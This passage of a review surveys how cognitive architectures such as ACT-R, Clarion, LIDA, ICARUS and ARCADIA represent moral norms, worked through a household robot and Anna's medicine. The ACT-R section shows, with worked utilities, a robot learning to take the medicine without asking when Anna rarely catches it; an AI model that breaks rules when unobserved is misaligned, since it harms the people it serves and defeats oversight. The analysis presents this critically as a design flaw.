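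Other moral models in ACT-R are hard to find. Hajdas searched five databases with "ACT-R" among his keywords, and InfoRob was the only ACT-R system that met the criteria for his review. Recent ACT-R work models related behavior, but not moral judgment itself. For example, *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025) models how people cooperate with AI in a game, where a norm of cooperation might influence their choices.

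### The medicine norm as a fact

InfoRob talks about norms for other people and has no occasion to follow them itself. The medicine norm shows what would happen if an ACT-R agent had to. A modeller could store it as a chunk:

```
medicine-norm
   isa        norm
   action     take
   object     medicine
   owner      someone-else
   consent    no
   emergency  no
   status     forbidden
   upheld-by  household
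```

This covers every part of the norm, including the community, and the robot can cite the norm once it has retrieved it. The robot also needs productions that request any relevant norm before it acts and abandon the action if the norm forbids it.

Suppose the household tells the robot about the norm four times on one day and never mentions it again. With time in days, the base level after t days is ln(4/√t). (ACT-R counts in seconds, but changing the unit only shifts every activation by the same amount, and the threshold can shift with it.)

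Suppose also that the robot's goal contains the items "take" and "medicine", each with a weight of 0.5. If their associations with the norm are 0.1 and 1.5, the context adds 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.8 to the norm's activation. With a threshold of −0.5 and a noise setting s of 0.25, the chance of retrieving the norm is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(A + 0.5)/0.25</sup>), where A is its activation before noise.

| Days since the norm was mentioned | Base level | Chance of retrieval without context | Chance with context |
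|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 30 | −0.31 | 68% | 98% |
| 100 | −0.92 | 16% | 82% |
| 365 | −1.56 | 1% | 26% |

After 100 days, the robot would miss the norm about one time in six, even with the right cues. If it saw the object only as a "bottle", it would lose most of the boost from context and miss the norm far more often. The figures depend on the settings, but with any positive decay rate the norm fades when nobody uses it.

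The robot could also retrieve a more familiar norm instead. Suppose it has used the permission "anything on the kitchen table is free to take" every day for 100 days, which gives the permission a base level of about 2.9. If the robot's request is broad enough to match both norms, it will retrieve the permission, even though the medicine norm is more specific and matters more.

A month after the last of twelve monthly reminders, the norm's base level would be about 0.02, well above the threshold. But the standard equation exaggerates the benefit of repeating a norm many times in one sitting, because it leaves out the *spacing effect*, people's tendency to remember material better when they meet it at intervals. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) describes a variant in which each repetition raises the base level only to a preset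 target. Twelve reminders in one morning would then do little more than one, and the norm would still fade afterwards.

The modeller could instead give norms a fixed activation, or treat a failed retrieval as a reason for caution. ACT-R flags such failures in the retrieval buffer, so a production could make the robot ask Anna. This would not help if the robot retrieved the wrong norm, because ACT-R would treat the retrieval as a success.

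### The medicine norm as a rule

The alternative is to write the norm as a production:

```
(p ask-before-taking
   =goal>
      step       get-medicine
      owner      someone-else
      consent    no
      emergency  no
==>
   =goal>
      step       ask-owner)
```

The rule does not weaken with disuse, because utility does not decay with time. The danger is a rival production that simply picks up any medicine within reach.

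Suppose Ben often asks the robot for a painkiller, and bringing him one earns a reward of 10. Anna always says yes when the robot asks for hers, but finding her takes time, so the reward comes 8 seconds after the asking rule fires. If the robot takes her bottle without asking, the reward comes after 2 seconds. Each use therefore moves the utility of asking towards 10 − 8 = 2, and the utility of taking towards 10 − 2 = 8. The designer sets the initial utility of asking to 10 and that of taking to 0.

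The first time the robot asks, the utility of asking falls to 10 + 0.2(2 − 10) = 8.4. After ten errands it is down to 2.86. The utility of taking is still 0, but the gap is now small enough that noise occasionally makes the robot take the bottle. Doing so once raises the utility of taking to 1.6, and a second time raises it to 2.88, just above asking. From then on the robot will usually take the bottle. A higher starting utility for asking only delays this. If it began at 1,000, it would drop below 8 after 23 uses.

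Punishment helps only if it is frequent enough. Suppose Anna catches the robot in a fraction q of cases, and the reward is then −10. The utility of taking her medicine moves towards an average of 8(1 − q) − 12q, or 8 − 20q. This equals 2, the long-run value of asking, when q is 0.3. If Anna catches the robot less often than that, taking has a higher long-run utility than asking.

The designer can prevent this by fixing the utilities, or by adding a consent condition to every production that could take medicine. The second method is safer, because noise cannot cause ACT-R to select a production that does not match. But it spreads the norm across many rules. And as in Soar, the robot could not say why it asked Anna first unless its designer had also stored the reason as a fact.

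Storing the norm in both forms does not fully solve the problem either. ACT-R can learn a new production by merging two that fire one after the other. If the robot repeatedly retrieves the norm and then obeys it, it may learn a single production that produces the same behavior without the retrieval. The stored fact then goes unused and fades, so the robot might end up following a norm that it can no longer state.

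### Human norms fade too

A psychologist might see no fault in this, because ACT-R is mainly a theory of people. People forget customs they seldom need, and they cut corners when the rewards are good and nobody is checking, so a model whose norms never weakened could be less accurate. Hajdas notes that researchers who model human moral reasoning often accept less than ideal behaviour if it matches human variability.

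The reply is reasonable, but the model would have to match the pattern of forgetting in people. Most people have never considered poisoning a neighbour, yet they easily remember that it is wrong. ACT-R could explain this if news, stories and gossip count as uses of the norm. It would then predict that people are slower to recall norms they rarely hear about, even serious ones, and an experiment could test that.

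Some forgetting is also useful, because a norm should lose influence once a community stops demanding it. But activation falls in the same way when nobody mentions a norm because everyone obeys it. If nobody in the household ever touches Anna's medicine, the subject may not come up for years, and the robot's memory of the norm will fade just as if the family had dropped it.

The reply is much weaker for a robot that has to act in someone's home. Augello and colleagues say they used ACT-R as a blueprint for building an agent and not to simulate human thinking, so the fact that humans have similar lapses would not justify a design like theirs. Anna needs the robot to leave her medicine alone even if she last mentioned it a year ago.

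## Clarion: moral judgment from drives

In the ACT-R example, the robot learned to respect Anna's medicine only if she caught it often enough, because every penalty came from outside. A Clarion agent instead computes its own rewards from built-in motives called *drives*, which include hunger, thirst, fairness, honour and care for others. The cognitive scientist Ron Sun and his colleagues have developed Clarion since the 1990s, mainly as a theory of human psychology. In 2013 Sun proposed it as a basis for explaining moral judgment.

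Sun, Wilson and colleagues explain in their tutorial *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture* why they built motives into Clarion. They argue that saying an agent maximises its rewards doesn't explain what makes anything rewarding. They add that a modeller has to hand-code an ACT-R agent's goals and that Soar has no built-in motivational process. By this account, Clarion is the only one of the three with something like moral motives built into its architecture. But wanting to be fair is different from knowing what norms people expect an agent to follow, and an agent can have either without the other.

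### Four subsystems, each with two levels

| Subsystem | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action-centred | Chooses actions | Picks up the bottle, or asks Anna |
| Non-action-centred | Stores facts and past events, and reasons with them | Records that the bottle is Anna's |
| Motivational | Holds the drives and the current goal | Responds to Ben's headache |
| Metacognitive | Sets goals and rewards, and regulates the other subsystems | Settles whether to deliberate or act from habit |

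Each subsystem has two levels. The bottom level consists of neural networks that hold implicit knowledge, meaning intuitions and habits that the agent can use but not inspect. The top level holds explicit knowledge as concepts and rules. The split follows dual-process theories in psychology, which Daniel Kahneman popularised as System 1 and System 2.

Each level of the action-centred subsystem recommends an action. The bottom level uses a network to estimate how good each action would be, given the situation and the current goal. The top level uses rules that match the situation and the goal. The metacognitive subsystem sets a *level of explicitness* between 0 and 1, and Clarion picks one of the two recommendations at random, with odds that depend on this number. It always follows the rules when the number is 1 and the network's habitual choice when it is 0.

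Gomez and Sun (2024), in *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control*, give a formula for the utility U of a given level of explicitness E:

U = E × (αV − c)

V is how much reaching the current goal would satisfy the agent's drives, α sets the benefit of explicit thought, and c sets the effort it takes. If αV is greater than c, more explicit thought has higher utility, so the agent usually deliberates more about goals that matter to it.

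Knowledge also moves between the levels. When a habitual action succeeds, the agent can extract an explicit rule from it. The agent then broadens the rule after further successes and narrows it after failures. With practice, the agent can also turn a rule it was taught into a habit.

### From drives to goals

Sun set out the scheme of drives in *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* (2009). Low-level primary drives are mostly bodily, such as those for food and sleep. High-level primary drives are mostly social. They include fairness, honour, *nurturance*, belonging to a group, having power over others, and autonomy. An agent can also acquire secondary drives through conditioning or from instructions.

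Wilson, Sun and Lynch (2012), in the part of the tutorial on motivation, give the strength of a drive d as

ds<sub>d</sub> = α<sub>d</sub> × Stimulus<sub>d</sub> × Deficit<sub>d</sub> + β<sub>d</sub>

- Stimulus<sub>d</sub> is how relevant the present situation is to the drive.
- Deficit<sub>d</sub> is the agent's own need or sensitivity. For hunger it can be a lack of food. For a social drive it is closer to a character trait, and it differs from person to person.
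- α<sub>d</sub> is the gain, which scales the product.
- β<sub>d</sub> is a baseline.

In their example for the drive to belong, the gain is 0.50 and the baseline is 0.20. With a deficit of 1, the drive's strength is 0.70 when the stimulus is 1 and 0.20 when nothing in the situation is relevant to the drive. Gomez and Sun use a simpler version without the gain and baseline, in which strength is stimulus times deficit.

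Many drives can be active at once, but the agent pursues only one goal at a time. The metacognitive subsystem scores each possible goal g by adding up the drives it would serve:

gs<sub>g</sub> = Σ<sub>d</sub> Relevance<sub>s,d→g</sub> × ds<sub>d</sub>

The relevance term measures how well the goal addresses drive d in situation s. Clarion then draws a goal at random, with odds that favour high scores:

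p(g) = e<sup>gs<sub>g</sub>/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>gs<sub>k</sub>/τ</sup>

Here k runs over all the candidate goals. The "temperature" τ controls how random the choice is, and at a low temperature the best goal is nearly always chosen.

After the agent acts, the metacognitive subsystem computes a reward from how well the result satisfies the drives. Suppose the household robot takes Anna's bottle without asking and she never finds out. Ben's relief satisfies nurturance, but an active honour drive goes unsatisfied, so the reward is smaller than if the robot had asked. The robot can therefore learn to ask even if Anna never catches it, provided that its reward module classifies what it did as a breach.

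### Two explanations of the footbridge

*Two Models of Moral Judgment* (Bretz and Sun, 2018) compares a motivational theory with an older one in which emotion and reason conflict, and presents a computational model of each.

The best-known version of the conflict theory comes from the psychologist Joshua Greene. On his account, the thought of pushing the stranger off the footbridge sets off a quick emotional alarm, while slower reasoning counts the lives and favours pushing. In most people the alarm is stronger, so they reject pushing. Pulling a switch causes little alarm, so they accept it because it saves more lives.

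If this theory is right, a mental burden should hamper the reasoning but not the emotion. An experiment that Greene's group published in 2008 supported this prediction, since a distracting task slowed people's utilitarian judgments but not their other ones. In 2009 Greene, Stewart and colleagues examined two factors that might set off the alarm: whether the agent intends the harm as a means, and whether the agent uses *personal force*, which means that his or her own muscles act directly on the victim. They found that the two factors interact, with personal force making people more disapproving when the harm is a means to the rescue. Someone who knocks a man off a narrow bridge while running to a switch also uses personal force, but people object to it much less because the man's death does nothing to save the five.

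Bretz and Sun's own theory starts from drives. They report that it explains human judgment more accurately than the conflict theory does. In their simulations, it accounted for the data that researchers originally used to support the conflict theory and for a wider range of findings.

In Clarion's equations, intention and personal force could change the stimulus term, if pushing someone to his death activates a drive against harming people more strongly than pulling a switch does. A mental burden could lower the level of explicitness, so that the bottom level determines the choice more often. Gomez and Sun say that circumstances can set the level of explicitness directly, without the utility calculation, citing Bretz and Sun's work.

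Separate experiments challenge a simple conflict theory. *Dual processes and moral conflict* describes three studies in which people solved dilemmas while doing a demanding second task. Utilitarian and deontological considerations conflicted in some dilemmas and agreed in others. People were less confident and found the problem harder when the considerations conflicted, and the second task did not reduce this effect. If only slow reasoning noticed the utilitarian side, the second task should have weakened the sense of conflict by burdening that reasoning. The paper concludes that fast intuition supplies both answers.

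This finding fits a drive-based theory rather well. Drives are implicit, and several can be active at once, so a person could feel pulled towards saving the five and away from killing the one before deliberately counting lives. But a conflict theorist can also accommodate the finding by adding a quick utilitarian intuition to the emotional side.

### What a good fit can prove

A drive-based model has many numbers to set. Suppose a minimal model has two drives and two verdicts, "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and is fitted to average human ratings of four dilemmas, which vary in whether personal force is used and whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Each drive has a gain, a baseline and a deficit, which makes six numbers, and the model also needs four relevance values and one temperature. If the modeller also sets the stimulus for each drive in each dilemma by hand, that adds eight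 more, for a total of 19. With 19 adjustable numbers and only four ratings to match, the model could fit almost any pattern.

A careful modeller would use earlier work to fix most of these numbers in advance. A good fit is then stronger evidence for the model, especially if the same settings also work for experiments that were not used to choose them. The wider range of findings therefore matters more to Bretz and Sun's case than how closely the model fits the original data. Comparing the two models also requires accounting for how many adjustable parts each has, because a model with more of them will usually fit better even if its theory is no truer.

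The stimulus values need the same scrutiny as hand-written descriptions of the dilemmas. If the modeller enters a high value for the footbridge because people dislike pushing someone, the model's output only repeats that observation.

Gomez and Sun's simulation of self-control depends on an assumption about how fast a drive weakens. They modelled an experiment in which one group of participants had to ignore distracting words in a video before doing two memory tests. That group averaged 32.88 and 34.87 on the tests, while the others averaged 34.68 and 38.32. Gomez and Sun describe these differences as not statistically significant. They attribute the lower scores to effort, which they say partly satisfies the drive for achievement and so weakens it. In the simulation, they made the drive weaken faster in the group that had to ignore the words (a rate of 0.54 instead of 0.36), and that group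 did worse on memory, as in the human data. They say the exact values are unimportant and do not claim a quantitative fit. The simulation shows that weaker drives can produce the effect in Clarion, but not that they caused it in people.

Even a close fit to human judgments would not rule out other mechanisms. MoralDM, a program in the Companion architecture, reproduces some of the same judgments using rules and analogies, without drives.

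### The medicine norm as a drive, a goal and a rule

Clarion has no drive for leaving Anna's medicine alone. The closest high-level drive is honour, if the modeller reads it as the motive to do what others expect. Ben's pain activates nurturance, which then competes with honour through the goals "take the bottle now" and "ask Anna first".

The figures below are made up to show the mechanism. They use Gomez and Sun's simpler drive formula with a temperature of 0.2, and each deficit is 1 unless the table shows otherwise. Nurturance has a relevance of 1 to taking the bottle and 0.5 to asking, because asking delays the relief. Honour has a relevance of 0 to taking and 1 to asking.

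| Situation | Nurturance | Honour | Score for taking | Score for asking | Chance of taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild headache | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 5% |
| Severe headache | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 15% |
| Severe headache, honour deficit of 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Emergency, honour still strongly active | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 18% |
| Emergency, honour barely active | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 88% |

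In the first two rows, the robot usually asks, but a worse headache makes it more likely to take the bottle, as with the utility ranking in Soar. The chance of taking the bottle never reaches zero, whereas Soar's "prohibit" would rule that action out.

The third row could describe a robot with a less scrupulous character, or a scrupulous robot that has spent hours asking permission. In Gomez and Sun's account, a drive can weaken as the agent keeps satisfying it, so the scrupulous robot might start taking things without asking. Like ACT-R's fading norms, this may be true of people but is undesirable in a household robot.

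The last two rows show that greater concern for Ben is not enough to make the robot act in the emergency while honour remains strongly active. The robot usually takes the bottle only if the honour drive drops sharply, which requires the network behind it to reflect the fact that nobody expects the robot to ask permission when a life is at stake. The network must therefore already contain the norm and its exception, since the drive equation only turns that knowledge into motivation.

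A modeller could write the knowledge down as an explicit rule instead. Clarion's action rules have the form "state, goal → action":

```
state:   medicine belongs to someone else
         owner has not agreed
         no emergency
goal:    relieve Ben's pain
action:  ask the owner
```

This handles the exception cleanly, but the goal is one of the rule's conditions. If the robot's goal is to tidy the table, the rule does not match, and the modeller needs another rule for that case. The first rule also recommends asking without recording that taking is forbidden.

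The rule also doesn't always determine what the robot does. If another rule matches and recommends fetching the bottle, both rules have the same default support, so they are equally likely to be selected, however important the norm is. The bottom level may also override both rules. At an explicitness of 0.9, the robot would act from habit about one time in ten, and more often under pressure. A modeller who wanted a firm ban could remove the action from the options using the metacognitive subsystem, which can filter the other subsystems' inputs and outputs. That would make the robot reliable, but the filter would still need a representation of the norm in order to apply in the right situations.

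### Knowing a norm and caring about it

Clarion can store a norm separately from any motive. The non-action-centred subsystem holds explicit facts, which could include the medicine norm. The action-centred subsystem can use these facts when reasoning is needed. The honour drive would then supply a motive to comply.

This arrangement would suit Malle and colleagues' definition of compliance. The stored fact would be the agent's knowledge of the community's demand, and the drive would make that knowledge matter to the agent. Soar and ACT-R can store the fact but have no built-in motive to connect it to. In Clarion, the modeller would still have to build the connection by making the stimulus for honour depend on the norms the agent retrieves. Sun describes Clarion as covering emotion, personality and morality "on the basis of motivation", which emphasises the drive.

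A model that represents only the honour drive cannot distinguish someone who doesn't know a norm from someone who knowingly breaks it. Suppose a guest takes Anna's medicine because everyone shares in his own home, and Ben takes it although he knows that she objects. They do the same thing, and neither has an active honour drive at that moment. Yet Anna would explain the custom to the guest and blame Ben. To treat them differently, an agent has to represent what each of them knew separately from what motivated him.

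Wanting to do something is also different from judging it right. A bystander on the footbridge may conclude that pushing the stranger would be justified and still be unable to do it. Someone reading about the case years later may condemn the push even though none of their own goals are at stake. A theory of moral judgment based on the agent's drives has to distinguish the drives that affect the judgment from those that affect only the action. The drives are also not reliably moral, since Wilson and colleagues list vengeance as well as fairness.

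In Clarion, instructions can also create secondary drives. If Anna told the robot to leave her medicine alone, it would acquire a motive to do so. But drives are implicit. The robot could not inspect this one or cite it to Ben, so it would need the stored fact as well.

### Rules extracted from a language model

Clarion's networks have had too little knowledge to produce these judgments on their own. In *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs*, Sun (2025) acknowledges that the small networks at the bottom level cannot hold anything like the range of human intuition, and that Clarion cannot converse in ordinary language. He proposes using large language models at the bottom level as the agent's intuition and keeping explicit rules at the top level to direct and correct them.

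In one of Sun's scenarios, someone in an unfamiliar house asks the agent for a knife. The agent has no rule for this, so it prompts its language model and gets the suggestion to try the kitchen. When the agent delivers the knife, it receives a reward based on drives such as achievement. In the scenario, the agent never asks whose knife it is or why the person wants it. A language model could probably generate both questions if prompted, and the top level could then check the answers against stored norms. Sun also lists the ability of explicit thought to veto an impulse as one of the interactions that a new architecture should consider.

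The language model's knowledge of norms would be implicit, so the agent would need to turn it into explicit rules before it could inspect or cite them. At the 2025 International Conference on Cognitive Modelling (ICCM), Joseph Killian and Ron Sun presented a method for extracting rules from a language model, but their work was about personality and contains no moral rules or data.

Killian and Sun (2025), in *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*, used 2,467 personal essays labeled for the writer's personality. They trained a classifier to predict one trait, openness to experience, from the output of SBERT, a small language model that they treat as a first step towards larger ones. For each essay that the classifier got right, they hid a few words at a time and measured how much worse the prediction became. The phrases that mattered most became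 rules that each count for or against openness when similar words appear in another essay.

In Killian and Sun's three examples, adding the rules raised the number of correct predictions from 311 to 315 out of 494, from 294 to 298 out of 494, and from 154 to 156 out of 247. They chose these examples to illustrate the benefits, and they call the results preliminary. They see more promise in the explanations the rules provide, although the rules applied to only 17% to 47% of the essays.

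A rule of this kind links a phrase to a label. If someone trained the same system on stories that readers had marked as acceptable or not, it might find that "without asking" predicts disapproval. That would be useful evidence about a norm, but the rule would leave out the norm's context and exception. The same phrase would count against a nurse who took Anna's medicine without asking to save Ben's life.

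## LIDA, ICARUS and ARCADIA: morality from general-purpose mechanisms

Unlike Clarion, which has built-in motives such as fairness and care for others, LIDA, ICARUS and ARCADIA contain nothing specifically moral. LIDA grew out of a program that finds new postings for American sailors, ICARUS is a general design for agents that plan and act in physical surroundings, and ARCADIA is mainly a model of attention. Researchers have tried to produce moral behaviour in each of them with general-purpose mechanisms. If this works, an agent needs moral knowledge but no separate moral faculty. In all three projects, the researchers wrote in a good deal of that knowledge themselves.

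### LIDA's cognitive cycle

LIDA, which Stan Franklin's group developed at the University of Memphis, builds on *global workspace theory*, a theory of consciousness proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars in 1988. The theory holds that the mind consists of many specialised processes that run in parallel and compete for attention. The winner's content is broadcast to all the others, so that any process with something to contribute can respond. According to Baars, this broadcast content is what we are conscious of.

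LIDA turns the theory into a repeating cycle:

1. *Perception.* LIDA recognises objects, relations and feelings, and places them in its workspace.
2. *Understanding.* These contents call up memories of related events. Small programs called *codelets* assemble everything into a model of the current situation.
3. *Attention.* Other codelets each put forward a part of the model. One part wins, and LIDA broadcasts it.
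4. *Action.* The broadcast activates matching *schemes* in procedural memory. A scheme consists of a context, an action and an expected result. LIDA selects one action and carries it out.

A cycle takes about 300 milliseconds, but cycles overlap, so between five and ten can occur every second.

Feelings supply all of LIDA's motivation. Each feeling is either positive or negative, and its activation measures its current strength. If Ben's headache distresses the robot, the part of the model that includes Ben is more likely to win the competition for attention. The distress then favours schemes that have it in their context, such as fetching a painkiller. An agent's values are implicit in these links between feelings and things. The links can be bad. For example, an agent may come to associate negative feelings with anyone outside its own group.

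### An argument about copying Photoshop

Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010), in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, described how a moral decision would run through this cycle. They think most such decisions take a single cycle and involve no deliberation. An agent starts to deliberate when a situation seems new, because none of its learned responses fits.

In their example, an employee who uses Photoshop at work feels the urge to copy it onto a home computer. The argument that follows is based on William James's account of the will from 1890, in which ideas come to mind and other ideas oppose or support them. In LIDA, attention codelets play these parts:

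- A *proposer* brings the idea of copying Photoshop to consciousness, which starts a timer.
- The agent's memory links copying with stealing, so the proposal retrieves the rule "thou shalt not steal". An *objector* brings to consciousness the thought that copying would be stealing, which stops the timer.
- A *supporter* brings up the point that most of the work would be for the company, and the timer starts again.
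- If the timer runs out before another objection appears, the agent acts on the proposal, unless some emergency intervenes.

Two mechanisms keep the argument from going on forever. A codelet loses some activation each time it reaches consciousness, and the timer runs for less time after each restart. Wallach and colleagues also planned a process that would monitor the whole argument and end it if necessary, but Franklin's group had not implemented it.

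The shrinking timer alone can determine a moral decision. Suppose Ben keeps asking for a painkiller, so the proposal to take Anna's bottle keeps returning, and the objection that the bottle is Anna's always takes three cycles to reach consciousness. If the timer starts at ten cycles and loses two with each restart, the objection arrives in time on the first four attempts, when the timer lasts ten, eight, six and four cycles. On the fifth attempt the timer lasts only two cycles, so the robot takes the bottle, even though it has learned nothing new about Ben's condition or Anna's wishes.

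With other numbers, the objection would win. Wallach and colleagues expect a strongly activated rule to outlast a weak proposal and push the agent towards a more creative one, such as phoning Anna. They also defend the time limit, because they want a practical agent that considers as much relevant information as it can before it has to act. The limit is reasonable when delay is dangerous. But when the only question is whether to break a prohibition, doing nothing is usually safer, and LIDA's timer favours acting.

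The design also treats exceptions and competing reasons alike. "This is an emergency" and "Ben would be grateful" would both count as support for taking the bottle, although an emergency should lift the prohibition altogether and Ben's gratitude should leave it in force. A modeller could write the exception into the stored rule, but the timer and the codelets would not use the distinction.

LIDA has one advantage over Soar here. Its rules are structures in memory that the agent can bring to consciousness, and LIDA learns from whatever it broadcasts, so an agent could later remember that it left the bottle alone because taking it would have been stealing. In Soar, a prohibit preference leaves no such record unless the modeller adds one. The LIDA agent still could not explain its choice to Anna, because LIDA's designers had postponed work on language.

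The agent could also lose this record through repetition. If the same rule comes up often in similar situations, LIDA may form a new perceptual category, such as "don't copy software without a licence", and link it to negative feelings. From then on, the category prevents the proposal from arising, so the agent behaves well without an inner argument and has no objection to remember. Soar's chunks and ACT-R's merged productions cause much the same problem.

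LIDA provides a procedure for starting, conducting and ending a moral argument, but not the rule against stealing, the link between copying and stealing, or the codelets that would detect morally relevant facts. Wallach and colleagues say someone still has to design those codelets. They call the architecture "morally neutral" because an agent built on it might follow strong impulses without considering anyone else's needs. LIDA also had no *theory of mind*, the ability to represent what other people believe and intend, so it could not have distinguished a guest who didn't know about Anna's medicine from Ben, who did.

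All this was still only a design. Parts of LIDA were running in 2010, but nobody had tried the Photoshop argument in a working program. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to build and test a complete LIDA to know whether it had enough moral acumen.

### A simulated care robot

Five years later, Tamas Madl and Stan Franklin built a LIDA agent that looks after simulated patients, which they describe in *Constrained Incrementalist Moral Decision Making for a Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architecture* (2015). Hajdas writes in his review that simple constraints limit the agent's behaviour and that it does no complicated moral reasoning.

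In the main scenario, the robot is feeding one patient when it hears a call that may or may not be urgent, and it has to decide whether to finish the feeding first. A diagnostic panel shows the robot's internal state during the simulation. Hajdas counts the robot among the systems that can disobey a human command on moral grounds.

Madl and Franklin deliberately kept the ethics simple because they judged that utilitarianism, or a mixture of explicit rules and learned values, would be too difficult to implement, especially when an action affects several people. This is a sensible way to start, since a care robot has a limited set of tasks and a designer can list many of the situations in which it must stop what it is doing.

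The simulation is weak evidence for the 2010 account of moral deliberation. Madl and Franklin listed more complex moral judgment and the full integration of deliberate decision-making as future work. They also said that LIDA could not handle constraints on the agent's thinking about its own thinking. The robot therefore shows that a LIDA agent can obey constraints in a small simulated world, but it does not test whether argument between proposers and objectors leads to good moral decisions.

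Hajdas found no evaluation apart from the simulation. A useful test would have compared the robot's choices with those of experienced nurses, including cases where the urgency was unclear. Recognising that a call is urgent may be harder than deciding what to do about it. If the simulation provides the urgency of each call, the robot needs little more than a priority rule, which a programmer could write without LIDA.

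### ICARUS: concepts and skills

ICARUS, which Pat Langley and his colleagues developed, stores long-term knowledge in two kinds of hierarchy. *Concepts* describe situations, and *skills* describe how to bring them about.

The lowest concepts apply directly to what the agent perceives, such as a hand holding a bottle. Higher concepts combine lower ones. On each cycle, ICARUS compares its concepts with its perceptions, starting from the bottom, and every match becomes a belief about the current situation. Skills have a similar structure. A skill for bringing Ben a painkiller might include a skill for fetching a bottle, which in turn includes reaching and grasping. ICARUS starts from a goal and works down through the skills until it reaches an action it can carry out now. If it has no suitable skill, it breaks the problem into subgoals, and it can store a successful solution as a new skill.

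Wayne Iba and Langley used this machinery to set out a view of moral cognition and examine one implementation of it in ICARUS. They concluded that morality is a special case of everyday cognition. On this view, an agent recognises a theft and plans to avoid it using the same kinds of processes it would use for a traffic jam, and only the content of the concepts and goals differs.

A modeller could write the medicine norm as a concept, shown here in simplified form:

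```
concept:     wrongful-taking (person, bottle)
true when:   person is holding bottle
             bottle contains medicine
             bottle belongs to owner
             owner is not person
unless:      owner has agreed
             an emergency calls for bottle
```

Because "person" is a variable, the concept can match Ben as well as the robot, whereas Soar needed a separate rule for other people's violations. The hierarchy also allows broader concepts. For example, "violation of property" could include wrongful taking and other cases. The agent could then apply one principle to many situations, if someone had defined each of them.

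However, a concept only classifies situations, so the modeller also has to give the robot a goal of avoiding wrongful taking. That may not be enough, because in its basic form ICARUS works on the most important goal that is not yet satisfied. Before the robot touches Anna's bottle, the goal of avoiding wrongful taking is satisfied, so the robot attends to Ben's headache. It might then take the bottle, recognise the violation and put it back. To prevent this, the modeller would need to add conditions to the relevant skills or have the robot check the predicted results of its plans.

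An agent must also represent the strengths of competing demands. A later architecture from Langley and his colleagues attaches numerical functions to goals and uses their weighted sum to guide planning. This could let an agent give a serious prohibition more weight than a minor one, but the numbers alone would not distinguish norms from preferences. Langley has since argued that an agent should be able to retrieve how its choices relate to norms and explain this in accessible terms. To do this, it must keep norms distinguishable from its other goals.

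Iba and Langley claim both that moral thinking needs no special *processes* and that moral *knowledge* has no special structure. One could be true without the other. ICARUS makes the first claim plausible, because general inference and planning can operate on moral concepts. The second is doubtful. The definition above does not specify who demands that people leave one another's medicine alone, or whether the demand is stronger than a wish. An agent could store this information in ordinary data structures, but it would still need to treat it differently from facts about bottles.

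A working implementation shows that general mechanisms can handle the case it was given, but the human mind may still have specialised ones, such as the inborn "moral grammar" that some researchers have proposed. Evidence from people would be more informative. For example, an injury that destroyed moral judgment but left all other reasoning intact would count against the thesis that morality comes from general mechanisms.

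### ARCADIA: what a sleepwalker lacks

Paul Bello and Will Bridewell of the US Naval Research Laboratory designed ARCADIA around attention. Its many components work in parallel, and on each cycle the system selects one item as its focus and makes it available to all of them, which resembles LIDA's broadcast. Much of the work with ARCADIA is unrelated to morality. For example, *Time-Based Resource Sharing in ARCADIA* (O'Neill, Bridewell and Bello, 2018) models the complex span task, in which people have to remember a list while repeatedly turning their attention to something else.

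Bello had also been asking what a robot would need before anyone could hold it responsible. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord (2015), in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, pointed out that researchers call everything from purely reactive systems to sophisticated cognitive architectures "autonomous". Bello and Bridewell (2017), in *There Is No Agency Without Attention*, gave the example of Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who attacked his parents-in-law while apparently asleep, killing his mother-in-law. The courts acquitted him because he had not acted voluntarily. Yet he had driven a car and found a knife, so by the usual definitions in AI he was an intelligent agent throughout.

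To explain what was missing, Bello and Bridewell distinguish three levels of control:

| Level | Example | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Control0 | A thermostat | Respond to known conditions in fixed ways |
| Control1 | A thirsty deer that smells a bear | Consider what might happen and choose accordingly |
| Control2 | A hungry man who has forgotten his wallet | Consult explicit norms, choose whether to follow them, and stick to the choice |

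The hungry man stands at a shop counter with a sandwich in reach. He recalls that taking it without permission would be stealing. He also knows that he could get permission by buying it, asking or negotiating, so he might offer to pay later. The norm helps him find a new option, whereas a prohibit preference in Soar can only remove an existing one. He could also decide to steal the sandwich anyway. Bello and Bridewell count this freedom as part of human-level agency, because their norms specify what an agent ought to do without determining what it does.

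To apply a norm in this way, the man has to ask whether it covers this type of item and this particular sandwich, whether he has explicit or implied permission, and what would follow from taking the sandwich. Bello and Bridewell argue that he can answer such questions only by directing his attention to them and keeping it there.

Bello and Bridewell place Soar at control1. A Soar agent can stop to simulate its options when it reaches an impasse, but they say that it lacks awareness of any information, including its norms. If they mean that the agent cannot reason about a norm, they go too far, since it can do so once a modeller has labelled violations in working memory. The criticism is more accurate as a claim about Soar's fixed machinery, which does not separate what the agent can reflect on from what it does by rote.

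### Two keys

The other half of control2 is commitment. In Bello and Bridewell's example, a woman who has resolved to eat healthily walks into the nearest café, notices that she is hungry and buys a donut because nothing else is on sale. She might have kept her resolution by predicting the temptation and avoiding the café. A person can also put the donuts out of sight, or displace an unwelcome thought by going over a shopping list. Each method works by controlling what reaches the person's attention.

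Bello and Bridewell later modelled self-control in *Self-control on the path toward artificial moral agency*. As Hajdas describes the task, an agent in a simple grid world is carrying a green key back to its base when it encounters a yellow one. Carrying the green key counts as morally good and picking up the yellow one as immoral. The run succeeds if the agent resists the yellow key and delivers the green one.

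Bello and Bridewell chose this task because they regard self-control as the foundation for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They have a good case where action is concerned, because an agent that drops its plan as soon as something attractive appears will fail whether it ought to maximise happiness, keep its promises or be honest. An engineer can therefore work on self-control without first settling which ethical theory is right.

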